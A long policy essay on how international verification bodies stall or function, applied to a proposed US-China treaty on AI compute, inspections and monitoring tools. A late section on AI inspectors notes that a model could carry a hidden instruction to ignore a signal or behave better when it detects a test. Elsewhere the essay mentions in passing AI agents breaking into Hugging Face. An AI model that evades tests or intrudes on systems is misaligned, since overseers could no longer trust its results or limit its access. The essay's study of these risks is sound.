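Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner in the 1970s, warned against making one compliance question depend on another, but researchers who study negotiation view linkage more favorably. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, argued that when two governments would each lose on one issue and gain on another, negotiating the two issues together can leave both better off. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, including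 those that failed, and found that offers of trade concessions made agreement substantially more likely.

This research concerns how governments reach agreements. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief and would hardly have accepted them without it. Linkage does more harm once a joint body is working, when a member demands something more for cooperation it has already promised. Russia would have rejected that description of its conduct in Istanbul, because it believed it had not received what it was originally promised. The founders of a joint body can make this kind of dispute less likely by writing down what each side will get and where it can complain if it does not get it.

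Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains why governments also delay before they reach an agreement. In his model, governments first bargain over the terms and then repeatedly decide whether to keep them. Earlier theorists had argued that governments cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a government that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. Fearon agrees that this expectation makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so each government has more reason to hold out for them. A clause worth 1 unit a year may justify months of haggling if the agreement will last twenty years, but hardly any if it will last one.

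Fearon's evidence from trade and arms control talks suggests this may help explain some costly standoffs. The founders of a joint body may therefore need years to negotiate a permanent agreement with strict rules. They can probably settle a short-term one sooner, but each renewal lets the members make new demands, as Russia did over grain.

### Rules for gathering evidence

Agreeing on inspection rules before creating the body removes one of the largest opportunities for delay. Argentina and Brazil did this, while the two Koreas left the rules to their commission, which never agreed on any. The rules help much less if members must consent each time an inspector applies them, as they had to in Istanbul. A party can also use old rules as an excuse, as the Soviets did when they rejected the American seismograph in 1959. Tests for AI models change faster than seismographs did, so rules that specify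 them would go out of date sooner.

Separating findings from judgements of guilt makes it easier for experts to agree, as it did on the Huawei board. But when a measurement has only one plausible explanation, the accused party has as much reason to dispute the measurement as the accusation. It may also accept the facts about a facility but dispute the facility's purpose, as the Soviets did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

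Publishing dissent prevents a member from hiding a disagreement, although readers may be unable to tell who is right. Publicity also has little effect on a government that doesn't mind the criticism. Russia, for example, went on holding up grain ships after the UN publicly named it.

Having each country's nationals inspect the other works best when both countries can retaliate against obstruction, as Argentina and Brazil can. The threat of retaliation is weaker if one country has much more to hide, or does not want to inspect the other. Inspectors can also stall by working slowly, as Ukraine accused the Russians of doing in Istanbul.

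A third party can keep working when the two rivals stop talking, but only if it has its own right of access, as the IAEA does in Argentina and Brazil. In Istanbul, the UN and Turkey carried on without Russia for only two days. A determined government can still keep a third party out, as North Korea and Iran have done.

### Rules for reaching decisions

A deadline prevents endless postponement if the stalling party faces a consequence it doesn't want when the deadline passes. That party will then look for a stage without a time limit, such as the opening exchange of questions under the Iran deal, or use the time before the deadline to remove evidence.

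Deadlines need not prevent useful talks, since both parties can agree to extend them. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments bring complaints about each other's trade policies, China and Turkey have repeatedly postponed a decision on a report about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles. In November 2026, WTO members gave them until 17 December, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). This kind of extension requires both countries' agreement.

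Graduated penalties make a threat easier to believe, because the accuser doesn't have to risk the whole agreement over a small breach. The American audit law, with its yearly count towards a ban, was closer to a graduated penalty than the all-or-nothing sanctions on Iran were. But a rich government may accept small penalties and continue the breach. It can also keep each breach just below the level that would bring the next penalty.

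Majority voting removes the single-member veto, but it doesn't help in a body with two equal members, where a majority requires both. Adding a neutral member would give a majority to whichever side that member voted with, so the two sides would fight over who it should be. A majority can also disappear, as the Western majority in the Iran deal's commission did when the United States left. An outvoted member can refuse to carry out the decision.

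Reverse consensus, under which only a unanimous vote can stop a step, prevents a veto even in a body of two. The founders can apply it to any step they don't want a member to block, such as opening an inspection, releasing a finding or imposing a penalty. With only two members, each can then act alone, so the founders need another way to discourage frivolous requests, such as giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year, as New START did.

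The WTO also uses reverse consensus but lets the accused country block a panel request once. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel to examine additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. If Brazil repeats its request at the meeting on 17 December, the panel opens automatically, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026).

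Reverse consensus can keep a vote from deadlocking, but it cannot make anyone admit an inspector. It also applies only to the decisions the founders chose. The United States has disabled the WTO's appeal court by blocking a kind of decision that the rule does not cover.

### The WTO's empty appeal court

Under the trade system before the WTO, a country that lost a case could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders ended this in 1995. Members now adopt a panel's report unless all of them agree not to, and the winner has never joined the loser in rejecting one. In return, the loser gained the right to appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. But members still choose the judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment.

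The United States began blocking some appointments in 2016, under President Obama. Presidents Trump and Biden went further, and since December 2019 the court has had too few judges to hear appeals. A losing country can still file an appeal, and the members cannot adopt the panel's ruling while it is pending.

Jorge Castro, the WTO's director of legal affairs, counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), though some other counts are higher. In February 2026 the United States itself appealed a ruling on its tax credits to the Appellate Body, whose seats it keeps empty (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

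The United States objects that the judges created rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In April 2026 it said that members had still not addressed its "fundamental concerns" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). This grievance is about the court itself, so it is more relevant than Russia's demand that the West reconnect a bank before grain ships could sail. But the United States is also blocking appeals between countries that have no part in its disagreement. In November 2026, a group of 132 members made its 102nd request to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again.

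The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system is not functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis. Over a recent two-year period, they adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the governments involved resolved eight others themselves. By then, 61 members had joined a substitute appeal arrangement, which had resolved two cases, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

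She has a point, but the WTO now works mainly for countries willing to accept a ruling. The substitute court cannot bind a country that stays out, and a losing country can escape an ordinary panel's ruling by appealing. The founders could have kept blocked appointments from disabling the appeals court by letting judges stay in office until members chose successors. Members have also discussed making panel reports final, so that there would be no appeal. A government determined to weaken the system might then target the budget or refuse to comply with rulings.

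### The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria

Renewals offer a similar opportunity. In August 2015, with Russian and US support, the UN Security Council created a team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The UN ran the team jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The team blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks and the jihadist group Islamic State for others. But its mandate had an expiry date, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto an extension.

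Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017. Two days later, the team issued a report blaming Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two more proposals, one of them from Bolivia, failed on 16 November. The next day, hours before the mandate ran out, Japan proposed a 30-day extension, which 12 of the Council's 15 members supported. Russia vetoed that too, according to the UN (2017).

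Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, said Russia would accept an extension only if the Council corrected fundamental flaws in the investigation. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, said Russia was protecting an ally. Russia may have had real objections to the methods, but Japan's proposal also included a request for a review of them within 20 days. The veto ended the work without the Council having to decide whether the investigation's findings were right.

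Supporters of the investigation then took the question to the OPCW's member states, who can decide by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to adopt *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), which instructed the organisation's own staff to identify the attackers in Syria. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility. The objection has some merit, because governments had joined the treaty without expecting its inspectors to name culprits. Supporters answered that the treaty already allowed members to review compliance.

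The opponents next tried to block funding for the new work. In October the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included it, but this fell short of the votes needed for adoption. The full membership passed the budget in November by 99 to 27. It also rejected a proposal by China and Russia for a working group to review how the staff would use their new power.

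Syria refused the new team visas and access to confidential information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW: Syrian Regime Refuses Access to Chemical Weapons Investigators*. The team worked from outside the country instead. By January 2026 it had issued five reports identifying the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

Under its mandate, the team establishes facts, but the member states make any final finding that a state has broken the treaty (OPCW, 2026). After the team's report on attacks in the town of Ltamenah, the Executive Council voted to condemn Syria, HSToday reported, and in 2021 Syria lost some of its rights under the treaty. These penalties did not persuade Syria to admit the team.

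The majority vote allowed the inquiry to continue without Russia's consent, but it could not get the investigators into Syria. A new government gave them full access only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. They were then investigating a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, and their report appeared more than nine years after the attack. Using 53 witness statements and over 15,600 files, they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinder.

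A body with two members could not take this route. The OPCW had 193 member states in 2018, and most of those that voted had no ally to protect in Syria. The United States and China would have no such majority unless they gave other countries a vote on their dispute.

### Whether strict rules drive members away

The best argument against adverse defaults is that governments will refuse to join a body that uses them, or will leave when one goes against them. A government that is unsure whether its successors will comply has reason to avoid a promise with serious consequences if broken. In Fearon's model, governments also bargain longer over rules they expect to be bound by. Several powerful governments have behaved in line with this argument. The United States, for example, accepted automatic rulings at the WTO and later disabled the appeal court. Consensus may produce weak bodies, but these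 can still be useful, as the Standing Consultative Commission was in the 1970s.

A government that would rather leave than admit inspectors would probably also keep them out under a consensus rule. If it leaves, its rival at least knows that it has stopped cooperating and can stop complying too. In a deadlock, it can claim to be cooperating while continuing the activity that inspectors want to examine. Governments and companies have also accepted strict rules when they wanted something in return. China accepted inspections to keep its companies on American stock exchanges, and Iran agreed that sanctions would return by default in order to have them lifted.

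This reply is more convincing for access than for punishment. A government may accept the risk of having to show an inspector a power reading after thirty days, since an honest government would lose little by it. It will be much less willing to let a rival impose sanctions or close a data centre because of an accusation. A modest default that both governments accept would therefore do more good than an automatic penalty of that size. If the founders insist on the penalty, they may get no agreement and lose the routine clarifications that a weaker body could have provided.

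Thirteen cases, plus the WTO and Syria, cannot show how often any of these rules works. These bodies left good records, often because their disputes became famous. The sample probably omits committees that quietly solved every problem and those that governments discussed but never created. Some of the evidence comes from officials who wanted their own body to look effective.

The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from that of the politics. Governments that intend to comply have less to fear from strict rules and are more likely to accept them, so good results under such rules may come more from those intentions than from the rules.

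Cases in which only one of the two changed are more informative, but they support different conclusions. China changed its position on audits soon after the American law passed, which suggests that the penalty mattered, although China's economy was also weakening. The grain centre kept the same approval rules while Russia became less willing to approve ships. The WTO's rules for appointing judges also stayed the same, and they worked for two decades until the United States decided to use its veto. In Syria, the 2018 vote led to findings that the Security Council had blocked, but the investigators did not enter the country until its government fell.

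## A proposed US-China AI verification body, tested against the record

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a US-China verification body in enough detail to test clause by clause. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, released it in November 2025. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty, and that many of their numbers are guesses. Their procedures are still worth testing, because governments that agreed on much milder limits would face the same choices about votes, access and deadlines.

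The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the upper limit.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be housed in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. An undeclared cluster above the size limit would break the treaty whatever it was running, and inspectors could establish the breach largely by counting chips.

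### The council and the technical body

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. It would also appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, to run the Coalition Technical Body. That body would collect declarations, track chips and coordinate inspections.

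The council acts only by consensus, and either of its two members can veto a decision of the technical body, so a government under suspicion could block any decision against it. The draft also has no rule for filling the Director-General's post or paying the staff if the members disagree. Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body also required consensus, and the United States disabled it by blocking them.

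Requiring consensus protects some parts of the agreement, such as the training limits, which stay in force unless both governments agree to relax them. Scher and colleagues present this as a defence against short-term pressure. But if the council deadlocks over an inspection, the suspected site stays closed to inspectors.

Training runs between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, and they would face no deadline. This resembles the grain centre in Istanbul, where each delegation had to approve every ship. A Chinese inspector could delay an American laboratory by withholding a signature, and China would lose nothing, at least until an American inspector did the same in Shanghai.

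The draft would also bring trade disputes into the council. Sales of chip-making equipment between members would need the council's consensus, so China's requests for such equipment and America's requests for inspections would go to the same two governments. Sales of finished AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. That would give China much of what American export controls now deny it and would settle one obvious bargain before the council first met.

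### Protections against a veto

The Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The Director-General could not use this power to order an inspection. It is unclear whether a member could use its general veto during the thirty days, so the first emergency might begin with an argument about the mandate, as the Geneva talks of 1959 did.

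Declared clusters have a better protection. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Under this rule, the imaginary state A in the first example could not have kept its cluster running by withholding records. But the technical body makes this decision too, so the host's government could veto it. The drafters could prevent that by exempting this one decision from the veto.

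The technical body's staff would have to pass everything they receive or produce, unfiltered, to both governments. Each government would also use its intelligence agencies to run its own verification effort. Both would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal things from them. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. A member could still block a joint finding, but the other would have much of the material it needed to reach its own finding.

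### A suspected American cluster

Suppose the treaty is in force and Chinese analysts notice an array of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building in Ohio, which its owner describes as a cold store. The towers would stand out because, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 3 per cent of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which gives off about 10 megawatts of heat.

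China notifies Washington, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. A cluster of that size could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, so it could finish a banned run before Washington had to respond. A run a hundred times larger would take almost four months, so an inspection could still take place before it finished.

On the fifth day the United States answers that the building stores frozen food. The draft has no test for whether an explanation is good enough, but China can reject it and ask the council for a challenge inspection. The case can stall there, because the inspection needs a yes vote from the United States, which has no deadline for voting. The United States can also argue that a photograph of cooling towers isn't the "credible information" that the draft requires. If China's better evidence comes from an employee, China has to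 either expose him or lose the argument. Meanwhile, the building stays closed to outsiders, as the Krasnoyarsk radar did for four years.

If Washington agrees to the inspection, it must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, the site may be kept under surveillance, and officials from a member country may search people and vehicles that leave. These measures would work well against the removal of hardware, since 10,000 chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, but they would not prevent anyone inside from deleting files.

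The United States could stall again over the inspection team, because both governments must approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of acceptable people, but the draft sets no deadline for agreeing on the lists and no penalty for repeatedly rejecting names. In Argentina and Brazil, repeated refusals of inspectors go to the IAEA's Board.

If the inspectors get in and find racks of chips, the council still has to decide by consensus that this is a violation. The United States could accept the number of chips but dispute what they are for. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave a precise definition to a later annex. Even if the council found a violation, it would need the American vote to demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions.

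China would have one remedy that needs no vote. A member with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The member should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in an emergency, and must publish its reasons. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured action. The council reviews the action afterwards, but China could veto any criticism of itself.

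If the council deadlocks, China must therefore choose between imposing its own sanctions, appealing to a Security Council where the United States has a veto, and attacking a building in Ohio. Scher and colleagues reply that states can defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. They chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling. The threat might be believable against a small country's secret programme, but it is much less believable between two nuclear powers arguing over a cold store. The Europeans hesitated for years before using a milder penalty against Iran.

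### A suspected Chinese cluster

If Washington suspected a hidden cluster in China, the same rules would apply, but the United States would probably have less evidence, because sales records would be a poor guide to what China has. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch could attribute another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

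Satellites are no better at identifying a small cluster, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre in its test sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Washington would then have to rely on secret sources, which would make its accusation easier for Beijing to deny, as in the dispute over the 9M729 missile.

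If both requests were pending, each government would hold a vote that the other needed. They might trade votes and inspect both sites, which would be a good result. They might also both refuse and leave both clusters running. Or China might offer its vote in return for American approval of a shipment of chip-making equipment. That trade would be within the council's remit, because the draft gives it decisions on both inspections and equipment shipments.

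### The same dispute with an automatic right to inspect

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. It models its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The draft reverses that default, so an inspection goes ahead only if a vote approves it. The ceiling could instead become a right, with each government able to order up to 20 inspections a year without a vote.

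The right to inspect would need a deadline and a penalty. Each government could settle its list of inspectors every January, after the other has had a chance to strike out some names, and neither could object to a listed inspector later. If the host did not open a site within 24 hours of a request, the other country's inspectors would stop approving training runs there until it did. The draft already lets inspectors withhold approval, so the penalty would need no new mechanism.

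| Step in the Ohio dispute | Under the draft | With an automatic right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Due within five days | China can wait for it or use one of its 20 requests at once |
| Decision to inspect | Needs the American vote, with no deadline | Needs no vote |
| Choice of inspectors | Both governments approve, with no deadline | From the January list |
| Entry | 24 hours after the council's decision | 24 hours after China's request |
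| Refusal of entry | Council acts by consensus, or China acts alone | Approval of American training runs stops |
| Report | Inspectors pass relevant information to the council | Inspectors also sign a count of the chips |
| Finding of a violation | Needs the American vote | Still needs the American vote |

Chinese inspectors would now be in the building by the second day. If they found frozen food, China would have used up a request and learned little of value. If they found classified government computers, the two sides could settle for a count of the chips behind screens, much as Brazil let the IAEA see the pipes at Resende but not the centrifuges.

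The cap of 20 inspections a year would push each government to save them for sites it had real suspicions about. The United States could use all 20 in January to look around China's data centres, but it would then have none left until the next year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the estimate probably misses many in China. Twenty inspections would therefore be far too few for routine checks.

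The penalty's main weakness is that it is mild. The runs it would halt are small by current standards, and a government secretly training a much larger model might gladly give them up. The treaty could instead require the host to switch off as many declared chips as it was suspected of hiding. This would hurt more but would also tempt the other side to make false accusations. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either government could then shut down much of the other's AI industry by letting licences lapse, and could ask for almost anything in return for renewing them.

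The United States would also keep its vote on whether a violation had occurred. But a count signed by inspectors whom Washington had accepted would be hard to dismiss, and China could cite it when suspending some of its own commitments, which would be a more believable response than an air strike.

### Checks that need no vote

Instruments could shorten many of these arguments by collecting evidence continuously, under rules the governments had agreed in advance. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must check both that the declared work on known chips is what the operator claims and that nobody is using undeclared chips.

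The proposal has six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The layers differ in how easily a host could stall them. A host can refuse to allow network taps or keep its engineers away from interviewers, but it has much less control over a foreign intelligence service or an employee who decides to talk.

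*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of a network tap. A device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It first rewrites the parts of each message where an operator could hide information, such as timing and address details. It then computes a short fingerprint of the contents and sends only that to the inspecting country. The operator keeps the original data.

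Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the data that match them. The data go to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to the inspectors. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, which the operator can use to confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Neither country has to trust a processor that the other may have tampered with.

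Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. The members would agree on the number of checks and a method of random selection when they signed the treaty, so nobody could argue later over which records to examine.

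The tap does not show what happens inside the data centre. An operator could still run secret work there, though it would struggle to get the results out over the cables. The design also assumes that someone is watching the building for hidden cables and for people carrying out disks. It can't detect undeclared data centres.

Recomputation checks what the chips are being used for. The operator declares a job and supplies its code and data, and a computer cluster that both countries have secured repeats part of it. If the results match, the job was probably real. Inspectors then add up the computation in all the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate based on the chips' power use. A large gap would suggest undeclared work, as missing kilograms of nuclear material would in the Brazilian-Argentine accounts. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code or data to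 fool a partial rerun, and that nobody can yet estimate precisely how much power a job should use.

Chip tracking addresses the problem of hidden sites. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a declared building. Older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search, enough for a hundred clusters like the one in Ohio. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government tries hard to conceal them. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public sources suggest.

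### What trials have shown by 2026

Most of these tools have worked only in friendly conditions or have yet to work at all. Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, meters built into chips to count operations have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

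The more mature methods are cruder. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises training. Power meters can reveal a large cluster, but no published study shows how often someone relying on them would mistake a weather simulation for AI training. Cankaya and colleagues have yet to build a demonstration device, which they think a small team of engineers could do in a few months.

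Baker and colleagues are optimistic that engineers can solve these problems, but they expect states to be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which is hard to measure in a pilot.

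Ansari suggests that inspectors need equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear stores, rather than equipment that nobody can break. This standard is easier to meet, but the treaty would still have to settle what the host loses if it refuses to explain a broken seal.

### What instruments cannot decide

Even with perfect instruments, the council would have much to disagree about. Under the MIRI draft, monitored training runs may use only methods on an approved list, and someone has to decide whether a new method belongs there. The technical body may pause a run if a model shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, but as the disputes over scores show, competent testers can disagree about what a model can do. The draft also bans research that would advance "materially" towards superintelligence, and no instrument measures whether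 research does so.

Baker and colleagues also point out that inspectors may prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without showing that the model is safe. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because it judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose much danger when merely running. It warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. A meter that could tell training from inference would not have detected OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

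### AI systems as inspectors

Before a monitored run, inspectors would have to read all the training code and have access to all the data, far more than a few people could get through. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had AI agents do most of their reading for the same reason. An AI inspector might also help keep the host's code secret. The two governments could put it in a sealed computer with the code and let it send out only a few agreed answers, such as whether the code uses an unapproved method and in which file. They could then wipe the computer, and no foreign engineer would have seen the code.

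Neither government would trust a verdict from the other country's model, but each could run its own model on the same records, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both measured the same two nuclear explosions in 1988. Where the models disagreed, human inspectors from both countries could look at the file in question. This would make the dispute much smaller than one about the whole run, although it would mean showing some of the code to the other country's inspectors.

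The governments could also agree on a single model that both could examine. A fingerprint would prove that the sealed computer held the right version. But engineers cannot yet tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every case, and the host could test code on its own copy until it found some that the model overlooked.

Each government could test an AI inspector by secretly inserting forbidden methods into dummy records and counting how many it found. A high score would show that the model catches the tricks its testers thought of. It would not rule out a hidden instruction to ignore a certain signal, or the possibility that the model detected the test and behaved better than usual. AI inspectors could therefore sort the records and flag suspicious passages, but each country would probably still want its own people to sign the finding.

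### Less ambitious proposals

Some specialists think any such body is the wrong aim for now. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two governments exchange practices without negotiating commitments. Officials would compare how they test models for dangerous skills in hacking or weapons-making, and how they reduce those risks. Each country would act out of self-interest, without making its safety measures conditional on the other's.

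They would keep export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. They say the 2024 Geneva meeting drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society, by contrast, criticised the talks for relying on generalists.

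Little in this plan could stall, because each side only has to attend. But the plan includes no verification. If a Chinese official described a careful testing programme, the Americans would have no right to check whether it existed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the talks, including agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two governments must first rebuild some trust, but say the talks might later cover red lines and release restrictions.

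US officials' resistance to outside limits supports their caution. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on and overtake it. Reliable verification would partly answer this objection to a one-sided pause. But President Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" would apply even to a treaty that both countries kept.

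China would probably object on grounds of independence and economic interest. MacCarthy and Schonander predict that Beijing would see pressure to restrict its open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. This is an American reading of Chinese interests, but it is consistent with China's long resistance to American audit inspections. Under the MIRI draft, both countries would have to accept much deeper intrusion than those inspections involved, and neither could force the other to agree by closing its stock exchanges to the other's companies.

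The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed something between an exchange of practices and a treaty. Its paper by Godek and Elmgren, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing forum with a coordinating group and subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The forum would agree on definitions, share information about risks, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The subgroups would bring in some of the expertise that earlier talks lacked.

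Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, cover a narrow subject and seem useful to both sides. The maritime talks also show that disputes over other issues can interrupt them. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

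Incident review is the part closest to verification, because specialists from both countries could compare the victim's logs with the developer's. Like the Soviet-American missile commission of the 1970s, they could clear up an honest mistake without calling it a violation. But the forum could not force the developer to hand over its logs. A first agreement could address only that problem, by requiring each side to preserve its logs after an alert and exchange a specified part of them within a few days.
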